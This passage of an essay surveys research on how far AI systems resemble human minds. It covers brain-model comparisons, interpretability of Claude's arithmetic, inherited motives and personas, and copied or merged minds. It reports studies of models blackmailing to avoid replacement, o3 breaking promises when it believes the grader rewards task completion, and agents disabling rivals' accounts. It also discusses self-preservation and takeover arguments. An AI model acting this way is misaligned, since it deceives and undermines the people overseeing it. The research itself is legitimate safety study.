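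Untrained models, whose settings were random, still scored about half as high as trained ones. This half of the match can't come from learning, either from human text or from the demands of the task. It seems to come from how the models are designed to combine each word with earlier ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that CKA, the score that Gröger criticised, gave similar results whether they fed the model real sentences or random tokens, so a match with the brain measured by CKA here could have had little to do with language.

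The learned part of the match seems useful. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), GPT-2 did worse on language tests when researchers altered it to match brain recordings less closely, and better when they altered it to match them more closely. This suggests that some brain-like features help with human language, but human brains shaped that language. A machine that never had to use human language might not need those features.

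### What human data brings with it

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from things people made, so it is very hard to rule out that they inherited their similarity to brains from that material. Huh and colleagues describe language models that arrange colours much as people perceive them. These models had no visual input, but they could have learned the arrangement from their training data, which included a large amount of text by people who can see colour.

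The researchers got roughly the same arrangement from the colours that occur together in photographs. Nobody described these colours in words, but the result is still weaker evidence of convergence than it first seems, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes. A camera built for bees would record ultraviolet, and a network trained on its pictures might arrange colours quite differently.

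People also photograph things that interest them, usually from eye level and with the subject near the middle, and the labels in ImageNet are categories that people find useful. Comparing networks with monkeys doesn't rule out this human influence. Monkeys and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so a network that picked up human ways of seeing would probably match monkeys too. Networks trained without labels also predict the activity of monkey neurons, so labels can't fully explain the match, but these networks still learn from photographs taken by people.

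Shared data can also make AI models resemble each other. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain why image and language models agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that many researchers are trying to build human-like AI, and that everyone favours designs that run well on the available chips. Models could therefore become more alike even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

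A robot with sonar and infrared sensors that learned by moving around, without labels or human text, would provide much better evidence. If it divided the world into roughly the same objects as people do, inheritance from people would be a poor explanation. People would still have chosen its body and surroundings, so testing several quite different robots would help.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

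A network may answer a question and explain its answer as a person would, yet have used a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a version of the model with some parts replaced by units that are easier to interpret, and tracked which units influenced the answer. They then tested their explanations by changing activity in the original model.

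To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

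The model uses the same mechanism outside arithmetic exercises. When it predicts the year of a journal's 36th volume, for instance, it combines the 6 with the last digit of the year before the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the unit for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the unit to compute its answer. But the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases it explains may not be typical.

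Other language models add in a similarly unfamiliar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, which got between 77% and 98% of 10,000 sums right. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with several circles that work like clock dials. On a dial with T divisions, the number a sits at an angle of

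360° × a/T.

On the ten-division dial, ignoring whole turns, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, where 5 sits. The hundred-division dial gives 95 in the same way. Removing the helix from a model's activity impaired its addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point.

Other researchers think such models use a collection of rules of thumb, which seems closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. The two accounts may be compatible, since "ends in 6" is a position on the dial with ten divisions.

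Claude's method partly resembles how people add. Many people, like the model, have memorised the sums of single digits, and some estimate first and then check the last digit. But the usual school method works through the columns in order, which suits someone with a pencil. Parallel paths are better suited to a model that has to answer immediately, because it passes the problem through a fixed number of layers, each of which can do many things at once. If the model can write out its working, it may well be able to use the school method too.

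Claude does not add by carrying the 1, although the text that trained it must contain many explanations of that method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal steps because it had no such guide to them. Someone who only asked the model how it adds would therefore think its arithmetic more human than it is.

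## Would AI systems keep the motives and habits they learn from people?

If a model's explanation of a sum can differ from how it got the answer, its description of its motives can also differ from what drives its behaviour. Language models learned from people to describe themselves as wanting to help and fearing deletion. Whether future systems would keep human motives depends on whether pretraining instils those motives as well as the way of talking about them, and on how later training changes them.

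### What pretraining passes on

Pretraining teaches a model to represent what the people in a text want and believe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models therefore have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful. By contrast, nobody in prehistory had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not evolve to aim at it directly. They evolved hunger, lust and love of their children instead.

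A model can understand a motive without having it, just as a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. But Carlsmith thinks that having human concepts so early makes a model's motives more likely to draw on them.

Human habits of reasoning are easier to measure than motives. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models make the same kind of mistake. A year later, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's models trick questions. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Larger models gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, until the ChatGPT models, which mostly answered correctly. If a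 habit learned from people makes a model less accurate, it may not last long once developers train for accuracy.

Later training can also add biases that look as if they were inherited from people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to chatbots. People tend to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action, and the chatbots had this bias more strongly. Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that these biases probably came from that training.

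In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, the broadest attempt so far to capture human habits in a single model. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. With few exceptions, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did. Its predictions also remained accurate when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

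Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by thinking as they do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often gave the answers that people had given to the original task, so it was probably relying on patterns in their earlier choices. Because Centaur was trained to match people's choices, its successes are no evidence that AI systems become humanlike on their own. They do show that developers can copy human habits in detail if they want to, even when the copy lacks the limits that gave people those habits.

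### Characters and emotions inside a model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text by almost anyone, so it can play many characters. Later training makes it usually play one of them, the helpful assistant. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant. Models that had only been through pretraining showed a similar pattern, in which the assistant's place was associated with human helpers such as therapists and coaches. The assistant character therefore seems to draw heavily on human helpers. But training ties models to it only loosely, since long emotional or philosophical conversations made them drift away from it.

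Anthropic's researchers reported something similar for emotions in April 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activity inside the model that was typical of each one. Then they changed these patterns in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Blackmail became more common when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and rarer when they strengthened the "calm" one. Most of these patterns came from pretraining, though later training had made the gloomy and reflective ones more active and the enthusiastic one less active.

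These patterns influence behaviour, but unlike a person's moods, they reflect the emotions of whichever character matters most for the next words. The "afraid" pattern becomes active when Claude writes about a frightened child and fades when the story moves on.

A small experiment suggests that further training can easily change the character a model starts with, even if nobody sets out to change it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, grade its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and used the grades as rewards. Sixty training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, others became Party loyalists or wrote hyphenated nonsense, and one began to describe its own answers as "a full Band 10/10". The original model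 always called itself Qwen and denied having feelings. Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings mean little.

### Imitating a motive and having one

In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) explains why we should be careful about inferring that a copy shares the hidden traits of what it copies. Monarch butterflies are poisonous, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Once we know that viceroy butterflies evolved to resemble monarchs, we can't infer from their wings alone that they are poisonous too. Similarly, a person who says "Hello!" normally intends to greet someone, but a one-line program that prints "Hello!" intends nothing. Pretraining rewards a model for producing the words that people produce, so the model's words are weaker evidence of intentions or other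 mental states than the same words from a person.

Schwitzgebel is mainly concerned with consciousness, but the argument applies to motives too. He also allows that a mimic may have the hidden trait, and viceroy butterflies are an example. Their resemblance to monarchs couldn't show whether they tasted as bad, so in 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings from both species and fed the bodies to birds, which found viceroys about as unpleasant as monarchs.

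A motive, in the sense of what a system tends to pursue or avoid, is easier to test for than a feeling. If a model stays honest when lying would benefit it and nobody seems to be checking, it has an honest motive in this sense, even if it learned honesty by imitation. Children who copy their parents' good manners for long enough have good manners themselves. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly treats motives as internal features that affect behaviour, stay partly the same across settings, and describe the writer more than the situation. To tell whether a model has such a motive, researchers have to change the situation, especially what the model expects to gain.

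### What shapes animals and language models

The contrast that Karpathy draws between the pressures on animals and on language models also leads him to expect different motives in each.

| Pressure | What it acts on | What Karpathy expects from it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive in a dangerous world | Animals | A lasting sense of self and a drive to preserve it |
| Natural selection | Animals | Drives for power, status and reproduction, plus fear, anger and disgust |
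| Life in groups | Animals | Bonding, alliances and close attention to what others think |
| Predicting human text | Language models | The ability to imitate any kind of writer |
| Rewards for completing tasks | Language models | An urge to guess what the task rewards |
| Selection for users' approval | Language models | A craving for approval |

Karpathy calls the result a product of "commercial evolution". The two groups in the table aren't fully separate, because a model can pick up animal drives second-hand from what people write. His sketch is informal and includes no measurements, but researchers have since tested its prediction that rewarding a model for completing tasks will teach it to work out what earns reward.

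### Do models learn to please the grader?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test for "reward-seeking", which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. A game-playing program that steered its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader and so wasn't seeking reward. A model that decides not to cheat only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking.

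Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They chose this over stating the grader's wishes in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

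One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants double, leaders want single) − R(grader wants single, leaders want double),

where R is the share of answers that use double quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against somebody else matters, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake.

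Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law on three coding-style choices with no correct answer, which took 36 specially trained copies for each stage. On average across 14 tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made them more obedient to everyone.

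The researchers then did the same with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Others learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
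|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, the model's odds of breaking its promise were roughly twice as high when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At the late stage, they were about 68 times as high. Documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks hardly changed the late model's behaviour, since it had broken its promise about as often before reading any invented documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its word most of the time, so it would have looked trustworthy in a test that rewarded honesty.

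OpenAI's *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of another model, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but it was less reliable for the user-pleasing copy on other tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

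Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks and from one training run. The honesty result also held in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to regulators. Even on programming tasks, the trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main kinds of test. The safety training o3 received before release might also have changed the result. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some important way, but until someone finds out how, it is unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

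People seek rewards too. Students learn what examiners like, and restaurants clean their kitchens when an inspection is due. Pretraining text describes many such people, so models may have learned reward-seeking from it. But the increase during o3's reinforcement learning came after pretraining, so it needs another explanation, and the obvious one is the grader's rewards.

A model that cared about little except its grader would still be unusual. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several simple motives that training may favour because they lead directly to success in training. The human equivalent of a thorough reward-seeker would be someone who made friends, played music and practised medicine only to have more children. Evolution did not give people a motive of this kind. As Bostrom observes, hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

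### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, if the amount of computing stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

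Suppose a model practises on 10,000 tasks, all involving spreadsheets. A trick that works only on spreadsheets can be rewarded 10,000 times, and so can the habit of working out what the grader wants. If the tasks are divided equally among 100 subjects, including spreadsheets, the trick can be rewarded only 100 times, while the habit can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare. In the model, each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start can be offset by multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

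The starting point still matters, because training can only reward what a model tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which habits that are already common gain the most. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each question, as R1-Zero did. A habit that appears in one attempt in five turns up at least once for 97% of questions, but one that appears in one attempt in a thousand turns up for only 1.6%. Pretraining makes human habits common from the beginning, so later training has many more chances to reward them than habits that start out rare.

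Doing what the user wants also works in many settings. It differs from seeking reward only where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on 2% of tasks, a model that always does the right thing will score 98%, and a perfect reward-seeker will score 100%. The reward-seeker's advantage is small, and better graders would shrink it further, but it exists in every subject, and training can repeat the comparison millions of times.

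Developers can also use reinforcement learning to strengthen motives they like. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations, and the model improved on most of the safety tests its researchers tried. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The trained model was also better at resisting prompts designed to make it adopt a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their data was poorer or because newer models had less room to improve. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to weaken the good traits that models learn from people, though researchers would still need to check whether a model trained this way is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty.

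### How alien could the motives be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to have strange motives. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they don't expect AI to take revenge on people for making it work without pay, because intelligence doesn't require the brain circuits behind vengefulness. They also don't expect AI to follow orders blindly, like a runaway lawnmower. They think a very capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant but might not care.

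Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no love of chess or desire to prove itself. A human player who lost those motives would probably play much worse, but Deep Blue didn't need them because it chose its moves by searching through huge numbers of positions. In a game the year before, this search led it to give up a pawn in what Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move".

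Deep Blue shows that skill doesn't require human motives, but it is less useful for predicting the motives of language models because it never learned from human writing. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. A superintelligent AI with such drives could take over the world and pursue them at the expense of everything people value.

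Carlsmith questions whether the drives will be strange. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or playing a character from fiction. He also thinks that anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of alien motives should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence against them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, goes further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he thinks it would be close but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

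Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motives will turn out to be quite alien once researchers understand them, and asks how much this matters for safety. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would, yet they can still be reliable enough to use. An AI would need exactly the right values if people let it run the universe unsupervised. He thinks developers should aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power. It could do this with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty, as long as that idea led to the same behaviour as a human one in every dangerous situation the AI actually met.

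People find it harder to predict how an alien motive will apply to a new situation. Carlsmith accepts this, and says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI to refuse power if it has strange drives. But he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that this would fail.

Carlsmith thinks human-like judgement matters most when someone has to extend a concept to cases nobody has considered before. His example is manipulation. Suppose an AI adviser could predict exactly how a voter would react to each of a thousand truthful ways of explaining a policy. Any explanation it chose would push the voter one way or the other, and people have no settled view of which choices would be manipulative. Carlsmith thinks such questions may have no objectively correct answer, only answers that people would accept after thinking in their own way. If so, different minds might come to agree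 on mathematics but not on ethics. An AI that had to make these decisions would need to inherit a human way of thinking about them.

### Does kindness need special wiring?

Cannell expects efficient AI to resemble the brain and to have familiar motives. In an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, a researcher who looks to the brain for ways to make AI safe, he argued that people are born with only a few simple drives, mainly curiosity and "empowerment", a drive to keep many options open. In his view, the drive for status can grow out of these, revenge is just planning while angry, and most of what people call values, such as wanting to save the world, comes from culture. He concluded that truly alien values would require an alien cultural history, which an AI raised on human culture wouldn't have.

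Byrnes replied that people take revenge because they crave it, sometimes even when it ruins everything else they want, not because they have worked out that it is useful. He thinks that revenge, guilt, pride and a sense of fairness depend on circuits that evolved because they helped people live in small groups, and that an AI that designs solar cells wouldn't need them. He pointed out that social drives vary a great deal among people, including those with autism and those without a conscience, yet people of every kind can be highly competent.

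He also imagined a developer called Alice who rewards an AI both for satisfying its curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. The AI would have one drive that humans share, curiosity, and one that no human is born with. Cannell thought this design would be disastrous, because a very capable AI would take control of the account and no longer need her.

By the end of their discussion, Cannell and Byrnes disagreed less than it first seemed. Cannell accepted that anger and altruism depend partly on inborn circuits and that a powerful AI could work without them. Part of the remaining dispute was about words, since Cannell used "values" to mean long-term goals and Byrnes was talking about the drives underlying those goals. They also agreed that developers should try to build in something like altruism, but Byrnes worried that they wouldn't know how, or would leave it out to see what happened.

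Byrnes has since tried to work out what developers would need to build. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he traces much of human decency to two inborn rewards. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you. He would leave out two other rewards, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them. The AI he has in mind would therefore be designed to have only the human social drives he approves of.

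Byrnes isn't sure this would work. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI might know nobody could ever catch it, so the same drive that makes a person honest could make the AI dishonest. He also sees a case for the opposite view, since people take pride in being honest even when nobody is watching. This uncertainty matters for any attempt to copy human motives, because people have never had to stay kind while being vastly more powerful than everyone around them.

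Language models are an unusual test of this dispute because they have learned from human culture without the inborn rewards Byrnes describes. They are often kind and helpful anyway, which supports Cannell's view that culture can pass on a great deal. But the late version of o3 kept its promise mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is roughly what Byrnes would fear from a mind that had learned about decency without a drive to care about it. That version had not been through safety training, so repeating the experiment on a finished assistant would be useful.

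### Goals that suit almost any mind

Some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. A robot whose goal is to deliver the post can't do so if someone switches it off, and it can do more with extra money, knowledge or computing power. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since it won't deliver the post if it no longer cares about doing so. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence". It is the best reason to expect some shared motives even in unconstrained systems that have learned nothing from people, provided they plan far enough ahead for these goals to be useful.

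It partly supports Cannell, who thinks curiosity and empowerment are close to unavoidable in a capable AI because they are useful for almost any long-term goal. Byrnes agrees about curiosity but doubts that it would lead to familiar interests. A curious machine might forever explore the patterns that a very simple computer program can produce. He thinks babies become interested in people partly because their brains come ready to notice faces and voices.

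Sharing goals such as acquiring resources makes two minds only slightly alike, because these goals reveal so little about what a mind ultimately wants. A miser and a charity both try to raise money, and we see the difference only in what they do once they have it. An AI that wanted to cover the galaxy in paperclips would collect resources much as a hospital founder would, until it had enough to start making paperclips.

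People also hold these goals in an unusual way. Most want to live for its own sake, and many keep seeking money or power long after they have any use for more. Carlsmith thinks an AI might come to value power or survival in this way too, and this could explain some of the bad behaviour seen so far. A goal that was at first only useful would then have become a lasting motive, as it has in people. But an AI that wanted to survive only to finish a job would have no reason to mind being deleted after someone moved an exact copy of it to a faster computer, though many people would mind this very much.

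## Would future minds be separate, conscious individuals?

A mind that can continue as a copy after someone deletes the original is not an individual in quite the way a person is. Each human mind comes with one body, so we rarely have to ask where one person stops and the next begins. *The Pando Problem* points out that many ideas in AI safety assume the boundaries between AIs are just as clear. Its title refers to a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system, so you could count Pando as one tree or as 47,000.

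### Why one mind to a body?

Human brains exchange information with each other very slowly. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. Sotala and Valpola (2012) note in *Coalescing Minds* that 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a single brain. If each fibre carried just one bit a second, the halves would still exchange at least five million times as much information as two people talking.

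Surgeons have sometimes cut these fibres to treat epilepsy. Sotala and Valpola describe the result as two minds in one head, and infer that joining two brains with a similar number of connections would produce one mind. But in 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two such patients could report a shape anywhere in their field of view with either hand, so their consciousness may not have fully divided.

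Separate reproduction also matters. Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, states that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is 1/2, so people evolved to care about their families but to put themselves first. For the cells of one body r is 1, and a skin cell has no descendants of its own to protect, so it dies on schedule for the good of the whole.

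Software need not have any of these barriers. Programs can exchange data at enormous speed, anyone with a program's file can copy it, and the number of copies depends on who pays for the computers. Distance would still slow communication. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would experience that as more than a minute. Parts of a mind that constantly exchange data would therefore have to be close together. Thought might still form separate clusters, each of which could fill a data centre.

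### Minds sold for parts

In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, competition splits minds into separate modules. People first upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate single modules, such as the one that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other people's minds. A module that follows a common standard can connect to more modules and so earns more, which pushes everyone towards standardisation. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.

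Uploads can then buy abilities instead of maintaining their own. An uploaded accountant might rent arithmetic by the minute, then hire a language module to write to clients, and eventually pay an executive module to scan its goals and manage its life. In a competitive enough market, an upload can't afford to keep doing its own sums. Each purchase saves money, but after enough of them there may be no complete mind left, even though nobody intended that result.

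The scenario fails if abilities work best in bundles of roughly human size, which Bostrom concedes is possible. In a footnote he points to a similar problem in economics, the question of why firms exist.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anybody works for a company when people could buy and sell every service separately. He answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each job, and often they can't say in advance exactly what they will need. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. But as a firm grows, managers make more mistakes and each extra task costs more to organise, so the firm expands until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

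The same reasoning works for modules. Suppose that buying a function from a specialist saves s on each task, that the task requires n messages between the specialist and the rest of the mind, and that each message costs c to send, interpret and check. Outsourcing pays if

s > n × c.

Suppose outsourcing a mental function saves 3 cents per task before communication costs, and each message costs 1 cent. Sending off a column of figures and getting back a total takes two messages, so outsourcing the addition saves 1 cent overall. But a programmer's sense of what to try next may need to draw on the programmer's memory 50 times during one task, so separating the two would cost 50 cents in messages to save 3. If a common standard cut the cost of a message to a twentieth of a cent, the 50 messages would cost 2.5 cents, and even this function would be outsourced.

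Better technology can also favour larger units, because it makes coordination inside a unit easier too. Coase observed that whether an invention makes firms larger or smaller depends on whether it reduces the cost of organising work within a firm more than the cost of trading in the market. His theory gives a good reason to expect units of some kind, but no reason to expect human-sized ones. The birth canal limits the size of a human brain, and that limit doesn't apply to a mind running in a data centre.

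AI agents already face problems of this kind. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, with the same tools and computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

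The disadvantage of dividing up knowledge may be shrinking, however. In one test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, did so in about 85%. These agents were complete models rather than modules, so the result bears only indirectly on Bostrom's scenario.

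### Copies that die for the group

Copying could also bind minds into larger units. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

An employer could start a rested copy of an emulated lawyer for each short task and delete it afterwards. Every hour of work would then come from a lawyer at her peak, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. A group could also test teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies and keep only the best. The copies could trust each other without contracts or police, because each starts with the same loyalties and is deleted before those loyalties can change.

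Most people would hate to be the copy that the employer deletes, but Shulman's argument requires only a few people who would accept it. Some might think deletion no worse than forgetting last night's party, since another copy carries on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a cause. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. If competition drives wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let the willing few outbid everyone else for computers.

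Such groups might also be dangerous. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys an enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and might regard the loss as routine.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same job would find it somewhat easier to share values, but he doubts that shared values would hold very large groups together. Loyalty is usually strong in a small team but much weaker in a nation, and even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind also loses much of what its copies learn, since there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains such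 groups offer. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that each copy's life will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself.

Contracts would keep the copies legally separate, but their lives would be hardly more familiar to us. On either account, an emulation with a fully human brain and a lifetime of human memories might exist for only an hour and know this in advance.

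The law might define individuals differently. A reader discussing *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to part of Bostrom's later book on AI, suggested treating all copies of a person as a single citizen, with one vote and shared responsibility for crimes. Another reader asked what would happen once a copy had changed so much that it wanted to leave. The first reader suggested a yearly quota for such departures, based on economic growth.

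### Merged minds and automated firms

Copies that have diverged might also merge again. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist merging with a physicist and noticing connections that neither would have known to ask about. The obstacles include private memories, incompatible goals and the risk that an enemy has planted a sabotaged mind. But they expect competition to favour minds that don't care about keeping their identity, and such minds might exchange memories as freely as bacteria exchange genes. Engineers can already merge neural networks that began as copies of one model by averaging their settings, though often with some loss of skill. Hanson's doubt about merging may therefore apply less to AI than to emulations.

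People probably couldn't keep up with AI by merging with it. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but that the human now adds nothing.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies several of these ideas to AI workers. A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace every middle manager and pass what they learned back to a central version. Patel uses Coase's theory to predict that firms would be much larger, because copies that exchanged internal states could coordinate easily. He doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, since a company still needs profits and losses to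 show whether its plans work. He is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms would operate.

The essay assumes that copies would pursue the same ends and almost never misunderstand each other. Anthropic's experiments cast doubt on this. Researchers told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some models were much better at making peace, and with Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. A sensible manager wouldn't give such orders on purpose, but departments of large companies often end up with conflicting targets, and copies of one model can evidently fight over them.

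### One model, many instances

Today's AI agents differ from each other mostly in what they have read. A developer trains one set of weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and can run it thousands of times at once. Each run, or instance, starts with the same weights but normally sees only its own conversation, files and notes.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* shows that two AIs can be the same in some senses but not in others, even though these kinds of sameness always go together in a person.

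| Two AI systems | Same weights? | Same conversation in view? | Same reward in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances in separate chats, scored separately | Yes | No | No |
| Two instances that each solve half of a maths problem, scored on the combined answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two different models that take turns in one chat, scored as one player | No | Yes | Yes |

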